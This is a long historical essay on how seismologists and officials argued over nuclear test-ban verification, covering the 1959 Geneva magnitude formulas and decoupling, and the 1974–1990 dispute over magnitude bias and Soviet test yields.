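The Americans and Soviets argued first about the seismograph. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with an instrument designed by Hugo Benioff of Caltech, which they considered the best available for short-period waves. The Soviets objected that it did not match the specification both sides had agreed on in 1958, and one of them tried to show that it distorted signals. Fisk replied that no existing instrument met the specification. When the Americans argued that the Benioff came close enough, Fedorov answered that the Bible was open to many interpretations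 but the 1958 report was not. According to Barth, no Soviet scientist defended the Benioff and no American criticized it.

The Soviets had better grounds for some of their other objections. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two largest usable explosions were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Soviets also had a physical reason for leaving out the stations at middle distances, since a layer deep in the Earth spreads out the waves that would arrive there. But the Americans thought the Soviets were throwing out whatever data they disliked. The statistician John Tukey told the Soviets that almost any other statistician would look very oddly at someone who handled data as they did.

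These choices produced the two rival formulas, M = 3.65 + log Y for the Americans and M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y for the Soviets. The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, and the gap between them widens as yields fall below that.

| Yield (kilotons) | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Soviet minus American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |
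| 45 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.65 | 5.53 | –0.12 |

The choice of formula hardly mattered for large explosions, which nobody doubted a network could detect. It mattered for small ones because small earthquakes are so common. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised this to 25,000, or about 68 a day. The Soviets lowered it to 7,400 and then, in their final report, to 3,000, or about 8 a day. Analysts would have to rule out each one as a test, or someone would have to consider an inspection.

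The formulas account for most, but not all, of this difference. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole unit of magnitude, so a gap of 0.55 should change the count by a factor of about 3.5. Dividing 25,000 by 3.5 gives roughly 7,000, close to the first Soviet figure. To get down to 3,000, the Soviets must have changed something else, perhaps the way they measured the earthquakes. Seismologists had three magnitude scales at the time, which did not quite agree. Yurii Riznichenko suggested, while claiming not to be serious, that an unobjective seismologist who wanted low magnitudes would choose the scale the Americans had used. Romney called Riznichenko's presentation "an incredibly complicated distortion".

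Later measurements suggest that both sides were looking for a single answer that did not exist. Richards and Zavales put the modern count at about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more. They also give 3.92 as the magnitude of a typical 1-kiloton explosion in wet tuff in Nevada, and 4.45 for one at Balapan, part of the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. By the same rule of thumb, about 9,000 earthquakes a year are stronger than the Nevada explosion and about 2,700 are stronger than the Balapan one. The 1958 estimate was therefore about right for Nevada, and the final Soviet estimate was about right for Kazakhstan. The Soviets may have been lucky, since they had not yet carried out an underground nuclear test.

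### Bethe, Latter and the large cavity

Hans Bethe's response to the theory of decoupling suggests that experts did not always follow their politics. Bethe wanted a test ban, and the theory was one of the best arguments against one, but he decided that it was sound and presented it to the Soviets alongside Albert Latter, who opposed any ban.

Panofsky says the delegation chose Bethe for this job partly because of his politics. The Americans feared the Soviets would see the theory as an attempt to wreck the negotiations, and hoped they would take it more seriously from a careful physicist known to favor a ban. Writing more than 45 years later, Panofsky mixes up the names of the two working groups and remembers agreement on some points where Barth found none, so his account of the results is unreliable. But his explanation for the choice of Bethe closely resembles what Farley had said about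 choosing a chairman in 1958.

There is also evidence from the time that people who wanted the talks to succeed supported raising the subject. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, Killian proposed discussing Latter's cavity with the Soviets and argued that the negotiations were worth continuing despite all the frustrations.

Bethe's reputation did not persuade Fedorov, who at first refused to discuss the theory. When the Americans insisted, one Soviet scientist argued that a cavity would have almost no effect on the signal, and another argued that it might make the signal stronger. Fedorov then turned on Latter and brought up the book Latter had written with Teller. "Why has he come here?" he asked Fisk. He wanted to know whether Latter meant to help end testing or to keep it from ending.

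The question was a fair comment on Latter's motives, but it had no bearing on whether a cavity muffles an explosion. Bethe's support for the theory should have made this obvious, because when someone accepts a finding that hurts his own cause, even listeners who can't follow the mathematics can usually rule out wishful thinking. Later experiments showed that the theory was right in principle, though the effect was smaller than predicted. Bethe said afterward that the Russians had seemed stunned, because the idea implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale.

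### Whether either side argued in bad faith

Robert Gilpin, an American commentator writing in 1962, blamed the Soviets. He thought they had tried to discredit the new data with "specious scientific arguments" and then fallen back on contrived technicalities. The Soviets accused the Americans of using one-sided material to undermine confidence in the control system.

Barth was more cautious than either. The verbatim records show that Fedorov's team tried to save the 1958 conclusions under all circumstances, but he found no proof of Soviet bad faith and no sign that the Americans had orders to stress disagreement.

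Some kinds of bad faith would not show up in the official records, though. At the end of the talks Harold Brown, one of the most active American delegates, sent a secret telegram to John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*, Brown wrote that the Soviets had privately agreed that a large cavity could muffle an explosion very strongly, and had then denied it in the formal sessions. He called their presentation on magnitudes "extremely dishonest". They had offered to leave the 1958 earthquake estimates unchanged even though they claimed to have better ones, and Brown took this as proof that they did not believe their own figures.

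The first charge is more serious, and Richards and Zavales give it some support. They write that after several meetings the Soviets admitted the theory was valid but said there was no proof it would work in practice. A scientist can honestly hold both opinions. Brown's account is worse for the Soviets, because in it they argued publicly that a cavity has almost no effect, which is different from doubting that anyone could build one. The second charge is weak, because an offer to keep the old estimates might have been an ordinary compromise.

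Brown was not a disinterested witness. The second half of his telegram recommends that the United States publicize the failure of the talks, announce that it felt free to test, and preferably resume small underground tests soon. He thought the government was unlikely to find "as good a peg" for such a policy again. He therefore had his own reason to emphasize disagreement and didn't need to be told to do so. His technical opinions could still be right, and on inspections he had a strong case. The Soviets wanted to rule out inspecting any event that seismologists could not locate to within 200 square kilometers. The Gnome explosion, which the United States set off in New Mexico two years later, would have fallen outside the area eligible for inspection under such a rule.

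Panofsky had a franker exchange with Fedorov in separate talks about detecting explosions in space. The Soviets would not list a certain kind of radar among the detection methods, apparently because it could also track missiles. Panofsky said their task was only to assess ways of monitoring explosions. Fedorov replied, "I am to take all factors into account." The remark was about radar and comes from Panofsky's recollection of a private conversation, but it suggests that Fedorov considered political judgment part of his job.

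The British are a useful comparison because their government badly wanted a ban. Brown reported that the British delegates wanted some kind of agreed report but substantially accepted the Americans' technical conclusions. If governments' wishes had fully determined scientists' opinions, the British should have been closer to the Soviets. But the British experts were not entirely independent of the Americans. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* lists Penney and others as having already gone over the evidence with Bethe, Brown, Latter and Romney.

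### Agency experts and campaigners in Washington

Members of Congress often turned to government employees for expert advice on detection. Carl Romney of the Air Force gave them his pessimistic estimates in 1959. By 1962 better data had cut the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes by more than half. Romney testified again at the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings in March 1963, where he said that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200. His earlier mistakes evidently had not disqualified him. That was probably fair, since he had made them from very little data, but a campaigner for a ban who had been equally wrong might have found it harder to be believed.

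Not all government experts were seen as neutral. Many critics regarded the Atomic Energy Commission's 1955 report on radioactive fallout as a biased justification for testing. The commission also had to withdraw its claim about how far away instruments had detected the Rainier test. It was reasonable to be more suspicious of the commission than of Romney's agency, because the commission built and tested bombs, while Romney's agency only had to detect other people's bombs.

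Bethe's standing in Washington shows that a scientist could campaign for a ban and still be trusted on technical matters. In the spring of 1958 he chaired a government panel on whether monitoring was feasible. The panel went beyond this technical question and concluded that the risks of a ban were small and the political advantages large. Opponents attacked this conclusion because the panel had no diplomats or political scientists. Teller also charged that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating, but this seems wrong, or at least exaggerated. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* sent the National Security Council the panel's report, which has an appendix by Brown and Bethe on concealing underground tests.

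The government kept asking for Bethe's help after that. In 1959 he told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hubert Humphrey that four simple changes, the same ones the Berkner panel had identified, would restore the Geneva network to its original capability. The senators released only a censored version of his testimony, and this account of it comes from FAS, where Bethe had once been vice-chairman. In 1961 he sat on another panel under Fisk. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*, Fisk lists Bethe, Press and Panofsky alongside generals, weapons scientists and intelligence officials, and explains that all of them took part as individuals. Bethe later led a review of the 1961 Soviet tests, which found that the Soviet Union had made sizable gains, a conclusion that must also have been unwelcome to supporters of a ban.

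Jack Evernden, Lynn Sykes and Charles Archambeau were less widely seen as neutral than Bethe was. In Barth's *Interview of Charles Archambeau* (1998), Archambeau recalled that some people accused the three of working against American security when they pressed for a ban in the 1970s. As one of the accused, he may have remembered the criticism as worse than it was. Bethe also had advantages over the three that were unrelated to advocacy. He was one of the most famous physicists in the world. He had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, and he had publicly accepted a strong argument against his own side, which made it difficult to dismiss him as a propagandist.

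Scientists who wanted testing to continue were also advocates, but this seems to have done them little harm in Washington. In January 1963 Teller told a group of influential Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. The congressmen were already skeptical of a ban and presumably invited him partly because of his opinions. Brown's telegram was as political as anything Bethe wrote, but it was secret, so it could not damage his public reputation. He became director of Livermore in 1960 and secretary of defense in 1977.

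On this evidence, advocacy damaged a scientist's credibility more than government funding did. Officials sorted the 1958 candidates by their opinions, Fedorov attacked Latter over a book, and Archambeau's critics questioned his loyalty. But the evidence somewhat overstates the difference, because nearly every expert on the subject, American or Soviet, depended on a government for money or data, so nobody could gain much by pointing it out. If half had been privately funded, funding would probably have become an issue quickly. The people who held a scientist's advocacy against him were also mostly those who disagreed with it.

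### Giving the data to one body and the verdict to others

In early 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviets accepted that threshold, though not the inspections that the Americans wanted with it. Because the limit was a magnitude, the two governments could agree on it without settling which of their rival formulas gave the right explosion size. American experts thought 4.75 meant about 20 kilotons. They had apparently switched formulas, since the one from Geneva gives 13. The Soviet formula gives about 7. The true figures were about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, so the limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union.

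The two sides disagreed about who should decide whether a suspicious event justified an inspection. In 1958 the Western scientists wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case and each country to have a veto. In 1962 eight neutral countries suggested that an international scientific commission should choose which events to inspect. The Western powers refused because this would have taken the decision away from the country that felt threatened.

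The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives international experts a smaller job. Its 50 primary seismic stations send records continuously to an International Data Centre in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary stations send theirs on request. The centre locates and measures events, screens out those that look natural by agreed criteria, such as great depth or strong surface waves, and sends its results and the original data to the member states. Their governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test. If the treaty comes into force, an inspection will need the votes of 30 of the 51 countries on its executive council.

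Countries have agreed on the instruments in advance, so nobody can object to a seismograph only after it gives an unwelcome reading. The screening criteria are also set before anyone knows which country the results will embarrass. These arrangements would have prevented some of the quarrels of 1959, when the scientists chose their stations and formulas after seeing the data and could all work out which choice suited their own governments.

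Shared data would not have ended the argument, however. Both delegations in 1959 were looking at the same explosions and still could not agree about them. But sending the records to every member state allows a seismologist in a country with no stake in the dispute to repeat the analysis. The organization in Vienna is funded by the member states it monitors, so it depends on them financially, but it doesn't depend on just one of them, as American seismologists did when the Defense Department paid for most of their work.

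The organization leaves the verdict to governments, so they remain free to disagree. After the American accusation against China in 2026, both governments could accept the organization's recordings of two tiny events and still contradict each other. The signals were so weak that the organization could not have settled the matter even by giving its own verdict.

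## The dispute over the size of Soviet tests, 1974–1990

At the end of March 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union began to observe the 150-kiloton limit they had agreed on in 1974. AFTAC soon reported that some Soviet explosions were well over it. American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, first in private and later in public. A group of seismologists, some of whom had worked for the U.S. government, replied that the officials were misreading the magnitudes.

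The limit had little to do with seismology. According to Van Der Vink and Paine, the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Stations outside the Soviet Union could easily detect explosions of any of these sizes. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from 1988, describes detection and identification as easy under the treaty and yield estimation as "remarkably contentious".

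### Why Soviet explosions looked too big

An explosion's body waves travel down through the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, before reaching distant stations. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs more of a wave's energy. The rock beneath eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out most of its tests, is cooler and absorbs less. Distant stations would therefore measure a higher magnitude for a bomb exploded in Kazakhstan than for the same bomb exploded in Nevada, a difference called the magnitude bias.

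Geophysicists had evidence from sources other than bomb tests that the rock under Nevada was hot. More heat flows out of the ground in the western United States than in most places. Body waves also travel more slowly just below the crust there, at about 7.9 kilometers a second under Nevada, compared with 8.2 to 8.3 under the Soviet test sites.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions in Nevada:

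log Y = 1.25m − 4.95

Here m is the body-wave magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The formula can also be written as m = 3.96 + 0.8 log Y, so a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by 0.8.

Suppose the Soviet Union sets off an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons and the bias is 0.35. The explosion would have a magnitude of 5.70 in Nevada but 6.05 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who puts 6.05 into the Nevada formula gets 2.61 for log Y, or about 410 kilotons, and reports a test at nearly three times the limit.

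In general, the estimate is too high by a factor of

10^(B/0.8)

where B is the part of the bias that the analyst has not corrected for. If B is 0.1, the estimate is a third too high. If B is 0.25, it is about double the true yield.

### The 1977 correction

Scientists working for the Defense Department had demonstrated the bias before the treaty was signed. Jack Evernden and John Filson published evidence for it in 1971, with the department's permission. Evernden and Marsh complain that the government refused to accept such studies even though its own scientists had done them. AFTAC's first estimates under the treaty were therefore too high.

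In 1977 Evernden, who had left the department eight years earlier, sent the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency an unclassified report explaining why body-wave magnitudes varied between regions and surface-wave magnitudes did not. By his later account, the evidence already pointed to a bias of at least 0.40 for the Kazakh site. The government conceded that year that a bias existed, but it followed the cautious advice of AFTAC's panel and set the correction at only 0.2. Ten years later Evernden and Marsh were still complaining that nobody had given a reason for the low figure.

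The magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests rose from about 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 over the following years. The table converts both magnitudes to yields with Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula. The government used its own secret formula, so its estimates would have differed somewhat.

| Correction for bias | Magnitude 5.8 | Magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kilotons | 630 kilotons |
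| 0.20, the official value in 1977 | 110 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 75 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 55 | 175 |

The largest tests roughly tripled in yield whichever of these corrections was used. With the official correction, the Soviet Union seemed to have kept to the limit at first and later tested at more than twice that yield. If the correction was 0.45, it had started far below the limit and moved up close to it, much as one would expect of a country that wanted to test the largest bombs the treaty allowed.

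In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and so brought tests of about 300 kilotons into compliance on paper. Within a year, Soviet tests again seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit by a factor of two. But if the true bias was 0.45 magnitude units and analysts corrected for only 0.2, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would have read as 308, about twice the limit.

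Carter could not have invented the bias to explain away apparent Soviet violations, because Defense Department scientists had published evidence for it while Nixon was president, years before there was a limit on the size of tests. It was still reasonable to suspect Carter's motives, since he wanted a complete ban and a Soviet violation would have been awkward for him.

### The charge of "likely violation"

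In reports to Congress in 1985 and 1987, the Reagan administration publicly called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the treaty. Administration witnesses argued that violations would matter militarily, because most warheads on Soviet long-range missiles by then had yields of around 500 kilotons, and tests at 300 to 450 kilotons would help in designing them. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory gave Congress a reason to worry less in 1987, when he said that the United States had finished its own large tests before the limit took effect and normally assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

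Robert Barker of the Defense Department told senators that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two. A Soviet test that seemed to be 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300 or as small as 75 "with 95 percent probability". The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. The true yield is usually much closer to the middle of that range, and the chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would register as 150 or less is under 1 in 40. The chance that three such explosions in a row would all register that low is about 1 in 64,000.

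These odds apply only to random errors. A country could cheat repeatedly if it knew that its opponent's correction for bias was too large. But the American correction was too small, which made legal tests look like violations.

In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, explained the charge to Congress. He said the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". But if the measurements were that poor, they were a reason to say that nobody knew whether the Soviets were complying.

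### Checking the yields another way

Critics needed a way to estimate Soviet yields that did not depend on the disputed correction. Surface waves provided one because they mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For explosions in hard rock anywhere, Evernden and Marsh give the formula

log Y = 0.762M − 1

where M is the surface-wave magnitude. An explosion of 150 kilotons should have a surface-wave magnitude of about 4.2, whichever country sets it off.

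In 1984 Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University published carefully averaged body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes for 33 Soviet explosions. When Evernden and Marsh converted them to yields, the uncorrected body-wave estimates were three to four times the surface-wave estimates. The official correction of 0.2 did not remove the discrepancy. A correction of 0.35 removed it for the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, in agreement with Sykes and Cifuentes, and 0.45 worked better for Kazakhstan.

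Evernden had also calculated the Kazakh bias from the speed of the waves. Hot rock slows body waves as well as weakening them, so seismologists can estimate how much a wave has weakened from how late it arrives. Soviet bulletins had listed arrival times for decades, including some from a station at Semipalatinsk, near the test site. Evernden used these times to calculate a bias of 0.45, give or take 0.02. Other researchers, who looked at which frequencies the rock had absorbed, reportedly got 0.35, but their estimate could be off by as much as 0.1.

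American intelligence on Soviet missiles offered a rough check on the bias figure for Novaya Zemlya. Intelligence agencies estimated, apparently without using seismology, that several new Soviet warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. Before the limit took effect, the Soviet Union had set off five large explosions of very similar size at Novaya Zemlya. A bias of 0.2 put these at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead, while a bias of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500 kilotons, within the agencies' range. The comparison assumes that the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full power, which Sykes and the others could not confirm.

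The error that made the Soviet Union look dishonest also made its weapons look more powerful than they were. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, an article in *Scientific American*, Sykes (1987) wrote that people had generally overestimated those yields and that the treaty had restrained Soviet warhead development. Evernden and Marsh calculated that all Soviet underground tests together came to 59 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) without a correction and 19 with the right ones.

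Even with Evernden and Marsh's correction, five of the largest explosions since 1978 came out above the 150-kiloton limit, at roughly 155 to 195 kilotons, with an average of 175. They expected some detail of the local rock or the formula to explain the excess, but they had not found it. Raising the bias only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.50, would reduce the average to about 150. They also argued that the Soviet Union would have gained no technical advantage by testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150.

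### What officials could reasonably doubt

Officials had better arguments than the one Burns gave. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, made the general argument that measurements from outside the Soviet Union were not accurate enough to verify the limit.

Scatter in the yield estimates made individual tests hard to judge. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if a country carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and the uncertainty was a factor of two, there was a 92 percent chance that at least one would be measured at 225 kilotons or more. A single high reading was therefore weak evidence of cheating, but it was hard to dismiss because a real violation would look the same. The two governments had agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, but an analyst could not tell from a seismogram whether a breach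 was accidental.

The geology was also uncertain. Almost all the evidence for the Kazakh bias was indirect, and the bias could differ by 0.2 between stations on similar rock in similar terrain. The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference between the American and Soviet sites at about 0.3 to 0.4, a little less than Evernden and Marsh's figure for Kazakhstan. Their formula gives a Soviet explosion of magnitude 6.2 a yield of about 265 kilotons with a correction of 0.3, 200 with 0.4 and 175 with 0.45. The comparison is rough because the two studies did not use identical data. An official could accept that the bias was real and that a correction of 0.2 was too small, and still be unsure how large the largest tests were.

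Some experts doubted the surface-wave check as well. Rock is often under stress before an explosion, and the blast can release some of this stress like a small earthquake. If that weakened the surface waves, the yields calculated from them would be too low and the bias would seem too large. Seismologists can check for stress release by looking for waves that shake the ground from side to side, since a simple explosion produces hardly any of these. By 1987, according to Evernden and Marsh, most experts agreed that stress release had not seriously distorted the results for the large Kazakh tests.

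The United States had not ratified the treaty, which delayed an exchange of yields that might have resolved much of the dispute. Some experts questioned how useful the data would be, because the treaty gave the Americans no way to check the yields that Moscow reported. Their objection was a good reason to measure an explosion on site, but a weaker reason not to ratify the treaty.

### The revision of 1986 and the tie of 1987

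By the spring of 1986 the government had changed its method again. In May Paul Richards, also of Columbia, told a House intelligence subcommittee that later work had required only slight changes to the argument in Evernden's 1977 report. He seems to have added that the government had recently adopted the report's main conclusion. Censors removed some of his words before releasing the testimony, so Evernden and Marsh had to guess the exact meaning of this second statement.

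Like Richards, several panels of seismologists working with government support had recommended a larger correction over the previous decade, and the government had increased it more than once. The 1986 revision probably stopped short of the critics' figure, since a State Department adviser recalled that the value used in 1987 was still much too low.

That adviser was Hafemeister, the department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987. He recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005) that six agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA thought it had not, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the secretary of defense thought it had. President Reagan broke the tie by siding with the latter three.

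Hafemeister believes politics decided the matter, because accusing the Soviets of cheating relieved the pressure on Washington to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's offer of a complete ban. He was on the losing side and wrote this account 18 years later, so his explanation of Reagan's motives is open to question. The agency positions he reports are more useful, because some are the opposite of what the agencies' interests would suggest. The Energy Department opposed the accusation even though its weapons laboratories wanted to go on testing, while the agency responsible for promoting arms control supported it.

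The Energy Department's position was consistent with the work of its own scientists. Livermore was one of the first groups to study the statistical pattern of Soviet yields, and found that it fitted compliance. In letters that Marsh quoted in 1983, a former director described internal laboratory documents that reported no evidence of cheating. The sitting director told Congress the same thing in 1985. Livermore's interest in testing does not easily explain its conclusion, because a finding of Soviet compliance weakened an argument against a total ban.

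### The 1988 assessment

Three congressional committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine seismic monitoring. Because the office was part of Congress, the agencies that had made the charge did not control the study, but the office still needed their knowledge. Its workshop on yields had 15 members, including Archambeau, Sykes and Richards, as well as the head of ARPA's nuclear monitoring office, a division chief from AFTAC and three people from the weapons laboratories. The office took full responsibility for the conclusions and did not claim that all its advisers endorsed them.

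The assessment, published in May 1988, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 might have best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When seismologists applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number seemed to exceed the limit. All the estimates lay within the 90 percent range expected if the true yields were 150 kilotons or less. The office judged that an estimate would have to reach about 180 or 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation was likely.

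The office also thought the government was underrating what seismologists could do:

| Method | Factor of uncertainty | Range for a reading of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Methods then in official use | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several kinds of wave combined | 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| Combined methods with calibration of the Soviet site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

The last row was an estimate, but it had some practical support. ARPA, a Defense Department agency, had combined body waves, surface waves and waves trapped in the Earth's crust to estimate the yields of Nevada tests, and had reduced the uncertainty to a factor of 1.33. The department was therefore paying for the improvements that made its own witnesses' figure of 2 look out of date.

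Gregory van der Vink directed the assessment, so his paper with Paine adds little independent support for its conclusions. Livermore's statistical work is better support because the laboratory had no wish to help the critics.

### Measuring explosions on site

The Reagan administration preferred a different method, CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how quickly the cable gets shorter. Analysts calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons.

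CORRTEX had its own weaknesses. Van Der Vink and Paine report that if engineers misjudged the distance between the bomb and the cable by one meter, the estimate for a test near the limit could be wrong by about 50 kilotons. For one American explosion of 62 kilotons, the readings gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons unless analysts knew which fraction of a millisecond of data to exclude. Seismologists needed much the same knowledge of the site to improve their estimates. CORRTEX also could not detect a secret test, because engineers had to install it beforehand. Frank Gaffney, a former Defense Department official, wrote in 1988 that people in the government who wanted to slow progress toward a complete ban saw these limitations as virtues.

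In 1988 the two countries held a joint experiment in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. *The Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said the yield was "clearly below" 150. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 155 is compatible with a yield of about 120 to 200 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, using distant stations, had measured 140, exactly the planned yield. The comparison was not fair, since TASS apparently knew the planned yield.

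The Americans were probably right about their own bomb, because they knew what they had built and had other ways to measure it. But the Soviet government had the same advantage when it said its tests complied. The US government had treated ambiguous readings of Soviet tests as signs of cheating, and now had to explain why an ambiguous reading of an American test was harmless.

The Soviet explosion mattered more for the old dispute because American analysts could compare a yield measured on site with seismic records of the same event. This let them calibrate the Kazakh site directly instead of inferring the bias from its geology. The U.S. government kept the measured yield secret, so outside seismologists could not repeat the calculation.

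### The end of the charge and the 1990 protocol

In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped describing the Soviet tests as likely violations. Its report to Congress mentioned only "past evidence" that some had exceeded the limit. According to Hafemeister, officials dropped the charge after the CORRTEX measurement in Kazakhstan and after properly allowing for the difference in geology. He thinks the measurement should not have been necessary, since Evernden and Sykes already had the right answer.

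On June 1 Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the treaty, setting out how to verify compliance. Each country could inspect the site of any test by the other above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the shock wave at the site and record the explosion at seismic stations inside the testing country.

These thresholds made a large violation much harder to hide. A country testing 300 kilotons would previously have had to make the explosion look like 150 kilotons, but would now have to make it look like about 35 to avoid inspection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) estimated that digging the underground cavity needed for this would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that someone might notice the work.

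The committee had access to the secret evidence, and its full report was classified. In its public findings it ruled out any major Soviet violation. It found that the record fitted either complete compliance or a few slight breaches, which it doubted would have had any military purpose. It said that estimates of the size of past and current Soviet tests had fallen because analysts had learned more about the geology, developed new methods and calibrated their work with on-site measurements.

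The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held that the government's inability to tell whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit was reason enough to negotiate the stricter rules that officials wanted. This is the best defense of the official side, and it did not require accusing the Soviet Union of cheating.

### Who corrected the error

None of the main participants was financially independent of the US government, and most had seen secret data.

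| | Source of money | Secret data | View of Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evernden | Defense Department until 1969, later the Geological Survey | yes, while at AFTAC and ARPA | complied |
| Sykes | Columbia and federal grants | probably some, as a treaty adviser | complied |
| Archambeau | universities and defense contracts | yes, on AFTAC's panel | official charge unfounded |
| Richards | Columbia and grants from ARPA, the Air Force and others | probably, since he testified to an intelligence subcommittee | official correction had been too small |
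| Livermore | Energy Department | yes | no evidence of cheating |
| Defense secretary's office, 1987 | Defense Department | yes | probably violated the limit |

Funding does not explain who was right. Defense Department scientists published early evidence of the bias, and a weapons laboratory rejected the charge of cheating. Senior officials and political appointees, who did not depend on research grants, defended the charge longest.

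Access to open data mattered much more. The critics used yields the United States had declassified, magnitudes from stations around the world and arrival times from the Soviet Union's own bulletins. Even without the official formula, they could show that a correction of 0.2 gave body-wave yields that disagreed with those from surface waves, and other seismologists could check their calculations.

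Freedom to publish was nearly as important. The Defense Department let its scientists publish their evidence in the early 1970s, which made it much harder for later officials to treat the bias as a secret or a political invention. If the department had classified the studies, Evernden might not have been able to write an unclassified report in 1977, and Congress would have had less reason to doubt administration witnesses' testimony.

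The correction came from both inside and outside the government. Defense Department scientists did the early work, Evernden continued it after he left, and Sykes and Cifuentes supplied new measurements from a university. Meanwhile, government panels were urging AFTAC to make the correction. The public record does not show whether the outside critics caused the 1986 revision or whether the panels would have achieved it without them. But insiders had known about the bias for years before the government corrected for any of it, so their knowledge alone was evidently not enough.

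The critics' reputations did not settle the argument either. The administration repeated the charge for four years after Sykes and Cifuentes published in 1984. Officials seem to have changed their minds because of a measurement made in Kazakhstan with the Soviet government's cooperation, using the method the administration itself had chosen. A new president and much better relations with Moscow must also have made the charge easier to drop, and Hafemeister's account does not show how much of the change was due to the measurement.

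## Seismology on private money and open records

In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The US government was then accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Western governments had wanted instruments on Soviet soil since 1958.

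### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The US government had already passed up a chance to put its own seismic station in the Soviet Union. In 1979, as Van Der Vink and Paine recount, American negotiators proposed one in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States decided that its new controls on technology exports barred it from supplying the equipment.

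The council did not need a grant from ARPA, and its records did not belong to an agency that could classify them. Its seismologists therefore avoided two of the main constraints on their colleagues. But they could work near the test site only as long as the Soviet government let them, and the Academy of Sciences was part of the Soviet state.

In 1986 the Soviet government had a good reason to let the American seismologists in. It had stopped testing in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States would join. American seismometers next to the test site would help show that the tests had stopped. The halt also left the stations with no Soviet nuclear explosions to record until testing resumed in February 1987. Before then, seismologists could use them to measure background noise and study how well the local rock carried waves from earthquakes. These measurements were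 useful for the argument about magnitude bias, but they could not replace a recording of a bomb of known yield.

In June 1987, four months after the tests resumed, the council and the academy signed a new agreement that moved all three stations and provided for two more from 1988. Van Der Vink and Paine do not explain the move, but the Soviet government may not have wanted foreign seismometers beside its test site once it was testing again. The council's seismologists might have lost their stations if they had accused Moscow of cheating, whereas an American who used the WWSSN's films could annoy both governments and still have the films. Almost no other American had the access the council's seismologists had, but it was not independent, because they needed permission from the country they were studying.

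They were unlikely to be seen as neutral in Washington either. The council later sued the government over Soviet test data, and even some of Charles Archambeau's friends disapproved of his work with Soviet scientists.

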